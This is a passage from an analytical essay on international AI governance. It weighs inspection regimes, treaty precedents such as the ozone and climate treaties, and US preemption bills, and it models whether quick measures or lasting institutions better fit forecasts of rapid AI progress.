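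Belfield thought the whole structure might take "years or decades" to build, starting with safety testing and regular summits. Governments were supposed to use the summits to agree on levels of risk that would require action. But Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that "AI Action" replaced "AI Safety" in the name of the 2025 summit, and that many attendees thought it resembled a trade show. Two years after the first summit, governments had stopped working on the agreement that the plan's next steps depended on.

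### Can inspectors check software?

The usual model for an international AI inspectorate is the IAEA. Shortly after Altman and Guterres endorsed this model, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued against it in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the London think tank Chatham House. They argued that the comparison fails because nuclear weapons require special materials that inspectors can detect even in tiny traces, while AI is mostly software that people can copy and use almost anywhere.

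Belfield answers that this is true of a finished model but not of training one. The largest training run possible by 2030 might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. A government would struggle to hide a data centre of that size. The argument depends on the most capable models continuing to need far more computing than others, and Belfield admits that better algorithms, or methods for training across many sites, would weaken it.

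Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 technical methods of control by how close they are to practical use. Of the six for verifying developers' claims, only physical inspection is ready now. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, but they cannot tell from power readings alone whether a data centre is training AI or doing other work, such as climate modelling. The methods a treaty would most need, such as chips that reliably record how much computing they have done, are among the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the chips would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

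An inspectorate founded sooner could visit large data centres and compare their records with the number of chips they had bought. This would give members some confidence about very large training runs. It would do little about a model already stolen or published, so it suits an agreement on how models are trained much better than one on how they are used.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ. For example, if a nuclear policy worked because inspectors could detect traces of uranium, negotiators know they need something else inspectors can detect before they copy the policy for AI.

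### What inspections showed in Iran and Syria

Even good inspectors can't make governments act on what they find. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes the case of Iran, whose secret nuclear programme was revealed by whistleblowers in the early 2000s. The IAEA then inspected the sites and found that Iran had broken its obligations, but all it could do was report this to the UN Security Council. The Council imposed sanctions, and the negotiations that followed led to a deal that took effect in 2016, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, after a change of president, and the deal became much less effective.

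The IAEA's inspectors could confirm a suspicion and measure what Iran declared, but they had not discovered the programme themselves. They also depended on Iran's cooperation, which Iran suspended after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. For months afterwards, the IAEA could not verify where more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had gone. An AI inspectorate would probably rely even more on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, because software leaves no residue for inspectors to sample.

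The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar weakness. In 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's rights because Syria had violated the treaty, but Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russia had itself used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil notes that the treaty's inspectorate did not officially investigate. In the convention's first 28 years, no member used its right to demand a challenge inspection of another.

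The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have vetoes in the Security Council. If an AI agency could only refer violations to the Council, neither would have much to fear from it. In the game, d might be high but F would be close to zero. The trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose would avoid the veto but would be hard to apply to economies that large. An inspectorate without penalties would still be valuable if both powers wanted mutual restraint and only lacked trust in each other.

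### Do states agree on the risk?

States founded the IAEA after seeing what nuclear weapons had done to two cities. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential or catastrophic risk, and that such fears distracted from harms already happening. Belfield answered that governments did not have to agree in advance, because testing each new generation of models would provide the evidence.

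That has partly happened. The hacking abilities of recent models alarmed even an American administration that had promised to deregulate AI, and Chesterman observes that cybersecurity worries were beginning to change governments' calculations in mid-2026. The objection is therefore weaker for cyber attacks than it was three years ago, though there is still no comparable agreement about losing control of AI.

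Governments may agree that a capability is dangerous and still want it for themselves. Hatz cites an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. The treaty let them keep their own. Trager and colleagues similarly argue that the permanent members of the Security Council all want to prevent a global catastrophe and to stop smaller groups from using AI to threaten them. The United States and China might therefore agree to keep dangerous models away from terrorists long before they agree to limit their own.

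### Could existing bodies do the job?

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks calls for an international AI agreement are premature. He thinks AI can improve existing weapons but is not itself a weapon, so governments should start by adding to the agreements they already have, and may never need one specifically for AI. He also thinks China might use negotiations to slow American progress, and that nobody yet understands AI well enough to write technical limits that would last.

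One advantage of amending an old treaty is that governments have already accepted its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans developing biological weapons, with or without AI. *International AI Institutions* observes that governments have increasingly extended existing bodies and rules instead of creating new ones. Afina and Lewis suggest that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that regularly revises its rules on radio frequencies, could take on AI.

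However, an amended treaty keeps the old treaty's weaknesses. The biological weapons convention has no inspectors, so a new clause on AI would add a prohibition that nobody could check. It would also cover only one of AI's dangers. No existing agency is responsible for checking how companies train general-purpose models, and giving one that job would require much the same negotiation as founding a new body. Existing organisations are a sensible place to deal with AI in aircraft or ships, but they offer less help with a race between the states that build the most powerful models.

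Lewis's point about timing is stronger, because a treaty written today might set the wrong limits. But as Guest argued, work on inspection methods can start before governments agree on limits, and reliable ways to measure computing may be at least five years away.

### What governments have set up so far

In March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* predicted that the world would get several overlapping institutions instead of a single one. So far this is right, and none of the main institutions can inspect a laboratory or restrict a model.

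| Institution or text | What it does | Time taken | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Studies | 21 months from the Global Digital Compact to a preliminary report | First full report still to come |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discusses | About 21 months from the compact to the date set for its first meeting | Next meeting set for New York in 2027 |
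| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Promises | Complete on signature, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies have signed |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Would bind its parties | 25 months from first meeting to adoption, and over 30 more since | One of the five ratifications it needs |

The UN panel is close to the commission that Ho and colleagues proposed. Like the IPCC's reports, its reports are meant to be relevant to policy without recommending any. Governments and others discuss them at the yearly Global Dialogue. Chesterman, principal researcher for the UN advisory body that recommended the panel, recalls that at the 2024 summit there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious. The panel could still matter if it persuades governments that racing is dangerous even for the winner, but the United States voted against appointing its members.

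The Paris Call shows how little governments and companies have to promise when they want a quick result. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared alerts would be useful, since a flaw in one company's model may well exist in another's. But the testing promise gives rivals little reason to trust one another, because each company decides when testing is appropriate.

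Only the Council of Europe convention would create legal duties. Negotiators first met in April 2022 and finished in about two years, slightly faster than the average for international agreements. Ratification has been slower. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a Council member, so the convention still needs four more. It takes effect at least three months after those requirements are met, so it cannot do so before April 2027.

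Even in force, the convention would do little about competition between states. It requires governments to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. It also leaves out most research on systems that developers have not yet released, the stage an agreement on frontier training would have to cover. Members will report to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors. The treaty may help citizens wronged by a government's use of AI, but it would give Washington no information about what Chinese laboratories are training.

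Guterres called for a framework that would go further in a speech in Barbados on 23 November 2026. He wants it within a year and with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He spoke weeks before leaving office, so his successor will have to do nearly all of the persuading.

Governments could meet the November 2027 deadline with a declaration like the Paris Call. Independent oversight is much less likely by then. Even the IAEA's founders needed almost three years to agree on a statute, and they left the inspection rules for later.

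## Do quick measures prepare the way for lasting institutions or take their place?

If governments answer Guterres with a declaration, it could become the basis for a treaty or an excuse for not negotiating one. The *stepping-stone hypothesis*, as it could be called, is that a narrow rule or voluntary scheme makes officials define the problem, collect data, train staff and learn to work with companies, all of which a later institution can use. The *substitute hypothesis* is that the same measure lets politicians say they have dealt with the problem, its weak standard becomes the normal one, and companies that have paid to comply with it resist anything different.

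Ideally, researchers would compare similar problems, some with an early weak measure and some without, to see which got a strong institution sooner. But governments don't adopt weak measures at random. When concern about a problem is growing, they may pass a weak measure first and create a strong institution later, even if the measure did nothing to bring the institution about.

It therefore helps to look for direct evidence as well. If quick measures prepare the way for lasting institutions, we would expect later laws to copy their definitions and new bodies to take over their staff and data. If they take the place of lasting institutions, we would expect opponents of a strong measure to argue that the weak one is enough, and governments to keep renewing temporary arrangements without strengthening them.

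The answer can also depend on when one looks. In 1947, 23 countries provisionally adopted the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) to record the tariff cuts they had just negotiated. They also planned an International Trade Organization, but the plan failed when the United States refused to join, and the provisional agreement took its place. Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, describe how GATT then acquired a council and a way of settling disputes, and led to the World Trade Organization, a stronger body than the one governments had first planned. GATT looked like a substitute for a lasting institution in 1960, but by 1995, after 47 years, it looked like a step toward one.

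### Ozone: research first, then limits

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, were damaging the ozone layer. Governments agreed on a research plan in 1977 and decided in 1981 to draft a treaty. That treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, provided for research, monitoring and cooperation. Many people were disappointed that it did not limit CFCs, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*.

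The limits came 30 months later, in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required developed countries to cut their CFC use to half its 1986 level by 1998. *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* explains that in June 1990 members agreed that developed countries would stop using CFCs by 2000 and developing countries by 2010. In 1992 they agreed to earlier dates.

Lawyers call the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer a *framework convention*. It sets a general goal and creates regular meetings and procedures, while separate protocols contain the specific duties. Governments that doubt the science can join without committing to much, and research may then persuade them to commit to more. The convention was useful even before it was in force. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* shows that governments adopted the Montreal Protocol a year before the Vienna Convention took effect.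 They already had a group of negotiators and a shared research programme, so they could go straight back to negotiating when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985.

The protocol also made later tightening easier. Expert panels regularly review the science and technology, and members can respond with an *adjustment* or an *amendment*. An adjustment speeds up the timetable for a chemical the protocol already covers, and it binds every member without ratification. An amendment can add new chemicals, but it needs ratification. Members agreed on one of each in 1990, 1992 and 1997, and each time the adjustment took effect the next year and the amendment the year after that.

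By the mid-2000s, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%, but the order of the treaties may not be the main reason. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States had so much to lose from ozone depletion that it would have gained from making the required cuts even if no other country did. American companies were also leading the development of substitutes. Such a government might have pushed for limits without any convention. This explains well why the United States wanted a deal, but less well how nearly 200 countries kept tightening it afterwards. That probably owed more to the adjustment procedure and to a fund that helped developing countries pay for the change.

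Even this success had a harmful side effect. The protocol encouraged companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Members did not agree to phase HFCs down until October 2016, 29 years after the protocol's adoption. The original rule had helped create an industry that members then had to regulate, although they could do so through the same treaty.

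### Climate: the same sequence, much more slowly

Climate negotiators deliberately copied the ozone treaties:

| Step | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | March 1985 | May 1992 |
| First protocol with binding limits | September 1987 | December 1997 |
| Protocol in force | January 1989 | February 2005 |
| Next round of limits agreed | June 1990 | December 2012 |
| Those limits in force | 1991–92 | 31 December 2020 |

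The second round of climate limits took legal effect on the last day of the period it covered.

Bodansky and Diringer suggest that climate negotiators moved to binding targets too quickly, "ahead of what the political traffic would bear". The negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol less than four years after the framework convention came into force, before members had learned to trust the system. But ozone negotiators had moved even faster, so speed alone can't have been the problem. Bodansky and Diringer mean that the climate negotiators moved too fast for the political will that existed, which is hard to measure without waiting to see whether a treaty stalls.

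Sunstein again explains this by national interest. Prominent studies at the time suggested that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every member complied, and the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against a treaty of that kind. In a reply, Magraw (2008) doubts that cost-benefit analysis can be applied meaningfully to climate change, and argues that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than cause ozone depletion. CFCs came from a limited range of products, while greenhouse gases come from power stations, farms, vehicles and many other sources.

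Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, just as only a few made CFCs. But the AI companies have no equally profitable substitute to sell, and governments do not agree that the benefits of restraint would outweigh the losses. On Sunstein's account, a framework convention on AI would therefore develop more like the climate treaties than the ozone treaties, unless governments changed their view of the danger.

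The climate treaties also show how an early compromise can become permanent. The 1992 convention divided countries into developed and developing, and Kyoto set binding targets only for developed ones. Negotiators had expected countries to change groups as they grew richer, but the division persisted, and China had no target even as it became the largest emitter. The ozone treaty was also more lenient toward developing countries, but it gave them ten extra years to comply instead of an exemption. Their obligations would begin after that delay unless members agreed to extend it, without the new agreement needed to end an exemption.

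### Lasting institutions can also get in the way

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare a single global institution for AI with a patchwork of overlapping ones. They see two clear advantages in a central body. It would have more influence, like the World Trade Organization. Environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking that organization's rules. A central body would also be cheaper to take part in, which would help poorer countries and campaign groups, who can't send people to a dozen separate meetings.

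But a central institution would take a long time to create. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially slow, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments. Founders would also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. The drafters of the 2015 Paris climate agreement limited its legal duties so that a US president could join without Senate approval, and the United States has since left it twice.

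Some effects of a patchwork of separate bodies could be good or bad. Governments can take an issue to whichever body suits them, which can weaken rules but can also get around a deadlock, as it did when supporters of a landmine ban left the UN talks. The bodies may contradict one another or gradually learn to cooperate.

The greatest danger they describe is a badly designed central body that nobody can replace. Such a body gives lobbyists a single target and may be unable to adapt as the technology changes. It could discredit better proposals by failing publicly, or block them by surviving without achieving much. They conclude that locking in an inadequate structure "may pose a fate worse than fragmentation". A weak permanent body, like a quick measure, could therefore take the place of a better institution, and it would be harder to get rid of than a weak temporary rule.

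Their historical examples show that each of these outcomes can happen, but not how often. They say that brittleness depends more on design than on centralisation, and suggest sunset clauses (dates on which rules expire), periodic renegotiation, and adding new functions in stages. In the meantime, they would watch whether existing bodies conflict, cooperate and fill gaps without being told to. Six years later, AI governance is still a patchwork. Its largest gap is that no international body checks how companies train the most capable models.

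### Safety institutes became a network

The national AI safety institutes started as quick measures. Britain and the United States set theirs up in 2023 without a statute. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, governments declared their intention to cooperate on AI safety science, according to the Australian government. The institutes formed an international network that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

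In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name suggests a narrower technical role, which may have made it easier for governments with different politics to stay.

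The members have produced work that a later regulator could use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the members had finished their first guidance for outside evaluators by July 2026. The guidance explains how to define what a test is for, choose benchmarks, draw out a model's best performance and record the results so others can compare them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

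The declaration signed in Paris on 9 November 2026, apparently the same text as the Paris Call, would build on this work. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format, and recognised that the network could help make results comparable. The version on the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) page lists nine countries and nine companies, whereas The Next Web counted six and ten. Of the network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan are on the Dutch list. Agreeing on a standard format may also take time. When members met evaluators and companies in San Diego in late 2025, they could not agree on how flexible a report template should be, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

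The institutes have been much less successful at gaining authority. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI's testers waited 17 days to regain access. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but more than two years after it won, AISI still depends on those companies' goodwill.

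This fits the substitute hypothesis, because a respected institute may have made a law seem less urgent. But British ministers also want AI investment and good relations with Washington, and might have delayed the law anyway. The main US federal bills support the stepping-stone hypothesis, because they would put a new regulator in the same department as the American institute's successor, but none of them has passed. The EU's representative in the network, the AI Office, is already a regulator, but its powers come from a law the Commission proposed before any of the institutes existed. So far, no member seems to have turned a voluntary institute into a regulator.

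### The fight over state laws

American law has already reused at least one definition. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York put the same threshold in their laws, and the FRONTIER Act uses it too. This is good evidence that a definition can outlast the measure that introduced it. It also shows that a definition can remain in use even if it is imprecise, since computing power was always a rough measure of how dangerous a model is.

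The duties that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft placed on large developers also appear to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, as DLA Piper's lawyers observed, although the draft's three-year preemption clause would have blocked those laws. The state laws would have prepared the way for a federal law that then replaced them. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced their general laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination.

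Trahan defended the deal to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. If Congress passed the bill in 2026, the override would end in December 2029. She called this a "forcing function" because Congress would have to return to the policy and judge whether it was working, which it had never had to do with its law shielding online platforms from liability. She also argued that the government would learn what permanent rules it needed "by putting in something quickly that will give us data".

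The expiry date would have given both sides a reason to negotiate, because companies would face state laws again and supporters of regulation would lose the federal duties. But the easiest deal would be to extend everything. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. The comparison is imperfect because that ban came with no federal duties that anyone would miss, but it shows that an expiry date may not make Congress reconsider a policy.

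Trade associations for software and technology companies supported the June draft, while consumer groups and the labour federation AFL-CIO criticised it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, narrowed the draft's override of state law to rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. The narrower override won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Lori Trahan's office.

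The narrower clause would still have displaced the most important parts of the three state laws, because transparency, audits and incident reports are most of what they require. The bill also did not tie the override to the federal duties, so if a court had struck down the duties, the override could have survived, leaving developers with neither federal nor state rules. Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in place.

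The early measures do not seem to have satisfied the public. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Companies may be easier to satisfy. They would have reason to defend a federal law that replaced several state laws with one weak standard.

### Making a quick measure reusable

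Some features that could help a later institution already have a record outside AI:

- **Transferable functions.** Inherited staff and rules helped the US consumer bureau open within a year. A quick AI law could likewise let a later regulator take over its staff, powers and records, including confidential reports from companies.
- **Reviews that can change the rule.** The ozone treaty's expert reviews led to tighter limits because members could adopt adjustments without ratification. California's yearly reviews of its AI definitions can only recommend changes. An expiry date without such a procedure has a weaker record, as the internet tax ban shows.
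- **Optional stronger duties.** Countries could join the European Convention on Human Rights without accepting its court. The court had issued only nine judgments by 1970, but every member later accepted it, and by 2010 it was making more than 1,500 decisions a year. An AI treaty could include an inspection clause that countries accept when they are ready, though this might take decades.
- **Voluntary procedures written like binding ones.** In the late 1980s governments agreed on voluntary codes under which exporters would get a country's consent before sending it certain dangerous chemicals and pesticides. A 1998 treaty made the same procedure compulsory.

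The last two examples come from Bodansky and Diringer, who were looking for agreements that had grown stronger. They warn that agreements can also stall or go backwards, but they don't count the voluntary codes that never became law. These features have worked, but without that count, their success rate is unknown.

Shared definitions and common incident reports are plausible for AI but less well tested. Legislators have copied the 10²⁶ threshold, but this does not show that copying it gave them a better or faster law. Incident reports would be most useful if governments counted the same events. For example, a new regulator could combine California's and New York's records only if both states defined an incident in roughly the same way. In the Paris declaration, the signatories merely "recognize the value" of aligning their classifications.

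The July version of the FRONTIER Act required a developer reporting an incident to give the date, explain why the incident qualified and state whether it involved internal use of the model. It left the rest of the report's contents to later regulations. A regulator that inherited several years of such reports could count the incidents but would often not know what caused them.

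## How does the expected speed of AI progress change the choice?

Legislators often put off such details because they do not yet know what they will need to ask. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, which scholars call the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course cheaply, but they know too little about its effects to regulate it well. By the time they understand the effects, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

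For example, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time exhaust fumes and congestion proved more serious, cities had grown up around the car.

### Acting too early or too late

Governments have made both mistakes with computing. Chesterman notes that under a literal reading of a 1980s US computer crime law, people could be jailed for sharing a password with their spouse. Governments then did little about social media for two decades and have struggled with its harms since.

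The speed of AI progress makes the dilemma worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while governments typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement a major law.

Their own figures quickly went out of date. In February 2026 they wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April the length had reached three hours on a similar measure, as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Methods are changing too, and developers can now improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power while it works on them. Legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training, like those in California and New York, may not account for this.

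Some experts think people exaggerate the dilemma. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed European specialists for *Governing rapid technological change*, and one replied that law sets out values for new technologies to meet, so it need not keep up with each invention. The American ban on robocalls supports this view, since the 1991 statute still covered cloned voices in 2024. But that statute dealt with a harm people already understood. A rule on how to train or test a frontier model has to address the technology itself, so it will probably go out of date much sooner.

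Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct. A narrow rule with an expiry date fits this advice, as does an agency that can amend its rules without a new statute, but a treaty that can be changed only with every member's consent does not.

### How soon do forecasters expect much stronger AI?

Many forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which has no agreed definition. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" to mean roughly a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. On 25 November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% chance that it would exist before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Hassabis's definition is more demanding and requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October he expected AGI in two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029,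 as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Earlier in the year he had said three to five years.

Both men co-founded the same company and have an interest in people believing its work will succeed. But Todd's comparison of forecasts with 18 months of results suggests that outsiders have made larger mistakes in the other direction. Professional forecasters and the general public expected far too little progress, and AI researchers did only somewhat better. In December 2024, for example, the median researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

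Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect anything they predicted in six months to take six to 18 months. If the same rule held for longer forecasts, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine. It may not, because Todd looked at much shorter predictions.

Other scorecards are less dramatic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That miss matters because hacking is the ability that later alarmed the White House.

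*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Two of its creators later found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put that advance between late 2027 and mid-2029 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). By July 2026, newer data suggested 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay the advance further unless AI sped up its own development.

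### A treaty against the clock

Guest's estimate of how long the United States and China would take to sign an AI agreement had a median of four years and a 90% interval of two to eight. Guest did not give odds for each year, but a *lognormal distribution* fits these three numbers. In this distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so talks are as likely to take less than half the median as more than twice it. The spread of the curve, sigma, is ln(8/4) ÷ 1.645, or about 0.42. The chance of a signature within t years is then:

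P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/4) ÷ 0.42)

Here T is the waiting time and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The last column of the table also includes Guest's 40% chance that the two countries would negotiate seriously at all.

| Years after political alarm | Chance of signature if serious talks take place | Chance including the 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 5% | 2% |
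| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 70% | 28% |
| 8 | 95% | 38% |

These figures are illustrative, and the smallest are the least reliable. The 0.05% chance of a signature within a year comes almost entirely from the shape of the curve. The real chance is probably higher, since governments finished the first world trade round in six months. The table also assumes that serious talks always succeed eventually, but trade talks often fail.

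If the necessary alarm had already spread through both countries by December 2026, the chance of a signed agreement before 2028, the date in Legg's forecast, would be about 0.1% even with serious talks. Within the two to three years Hassabis forecasts, it would be between 5% and 25%. If his forecast really means two to nine years, the chance would be anywhere from 5% to 97%, so the forecast is little help in judging whether a treaty would arrive in time.

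But Guest's four years for negotiation start from a moment of widespread alarm, which has probably not come yet. American officials worry more about AI hacking than about losing control of AI. Meanwhile, AI development continues. If the alarm comes in December 2027, the chance of a signed agreement by December 2029 falls from 25% to 5%.

### Why short forecasts do not settle the matter

Measures that work now, such as chip controls, incident reports and tests by existing institutes, are the better choice for the first year or two. If AGI is two years away, slower work such as negotiating treaties can still be worth starting, and the short forecast may even make it more valuable.

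Suppose negotiators drafted a text and researchers tested ways of monitoring chips before any alarm, and this cut the median time to signing from four years to three. With the same spread, the chance of signing within three years of the alarm would double, from 25% to 50%. The gain would be 12 percentage points for a two-year deadline and 19 for a five-year one. It would be less than one point for a one-year deadline, because even a faster treaty would almost certainly be late, and only four points for an eight-year deadline, because negotiators would probably finish in time anyway. Preparation therefore matters most if the deadline is about three or four years away. Someone who accepts Hassabis's forecast has more reason to start treaty work now than someone who expects AGI in a decade. Someone certain of AGI by the end of 2027 has very little reason to do so.

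A crisis could also shorten negotiations. If it cut the median to two years, the chance of signing within three years would be 83%. But Guest's four-year figure already assumes frightened governments, so reducing it for a crisis would count the effect of fear twice. Past crises helped most when negotiators already had a text or an organisation to build on, which is another argument for preparing early.

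The deadline for useful regulation depends on the harm, and may fall before or after AGI arrives. Some dangers come sooner, as the hacking abilities of current models show. Others may take years to develop, since even very capable systems need time to spread through an economy. Todd notes that forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. A treaty signed a year after AGI could not undo an earlier disaster, but it could still limit what governments and companies did next. The comparison therefore requires an estimate of the time until some harm becomes irreversible, which Guest had not made.

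Forecasts of rapid AI progress also affect politicians' incentives. A leader gains little from preventing an accident in the 2040s, but could still be in office for one in 2028. However, only quick measures would be ready by then. Ojanen and colleagues argue that the electoral calendar matters less in AI than in other fields because powerful companies set much of the timetable. That seems right for model releases, but companies cannot pass statutes or ratify treaties.

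National institutions can be ready much sooner than a treaty body. Britain's AI institute published its first test results 13 months after ministers announced the taskforce it grew out of, and the US consumer bureau took its first enforcement action 37 months after the government proposed creating the bureau. At those speeds, a testing body founded now could be working before Hassabis's earliest date, and a national regulator might start enforcing its rules shortly after his latest one.

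### When each course wins

How long a danger lasts can matter as much as how soon it arrives. Suppose AI would cause the same amount of harm every year. A quick rule starts after one year, prevents 20% of the harm, and goes out of date four years later. Governments have a 50% chance of creating a lasting institution, which would start work after five years and prevent half of the harm from then on, or 25% on average after allowing for the chance that it is never created. The numbers are made up, apart from the 50%, which is close to the success rate of North American trade talks.

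Over its lifetime, the quick rule prevents 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 of a year's harm. If the danger lasts H years, the institution prevents 0.25 × (H − 5) on average. The two are equal when H is 8.2, so the quick rule does more good if the danger lasts less than about eight years, and the institution does more good if it lasts longer. Over 30 years, the institution prevents nearly eight times as much harm. Other assumptions move the break-even point:

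| Change to the example | The institution does more good if the danger lasts over |
|---|---|
| None | 8 years |
| The institution starts after 3 years instead of 5 | 6 years |
| Fast AI progress makes the rule out of date after 2 years | 7 years |
| Governments have a 20% chance of creating the institution | 13 years |
| Slow AI progress keeps the rule useful for 10 years | 13 years |
| Officials keep the rule up to date indefinitely | 21 years |

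Slower AI progress helps both options, because it gives governments more time to build institutions and keeps narrow rules accurate for longer. Faster progress leaves less time to build institutions and makes narrow rules outdated sooner, so a government can be left with an outdated rule before its institution is ready. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, so a government can't safely plan for just one of these cases.

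A single irreversible disaster would change the calculation, because only the protection in force when it struck would matter. In the example, the institution would not yet exist in year three, so only the quick rule would help if the disaster came then. By year ten the rule would be out of date, and only the institution could help.

Governments can also do both, and in the example the benefits add up unless the quick rule makes politicians less willing to create the institution. If the danger lasts ten years, the rule does more harm than good only if it cuts the chance of creating the institution by more than 32 percentage points. If the danger lasts 30 years, a cut of just over six points is enough. People who expect AI to be dangerous for decades should therefore worry much more about quick rules taking the place of institutions than people who expect one critical period in the next few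 years.

The example also leaves out the harm that bad rules can do. Hassabis says that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", but he has also proposed a standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). These positions are compatible if the body writes few rules at first and learns from its tests. A lasting institution with the wrong rules could be worse than a bad rule that soon expires. International rules have a further drawback. Bengio and colleagues point out that when countries follow a common standard, they have fewer chances to try different approaches and find out which works.

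### What European experts expected

The chance that governments will create strong institutions at all is among the hardest of these assumptions to estimate. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed European policymakers, academics, campaigners and a few people from industry. In the first round, 86% thought it desirable for the world to have robust instruments of global AI governance, such as treaties or international bodies, by 2030. Respondents were divided on whether this would happen, with 28% considering it likely, 37% considering it unlikely and the rest neutral.

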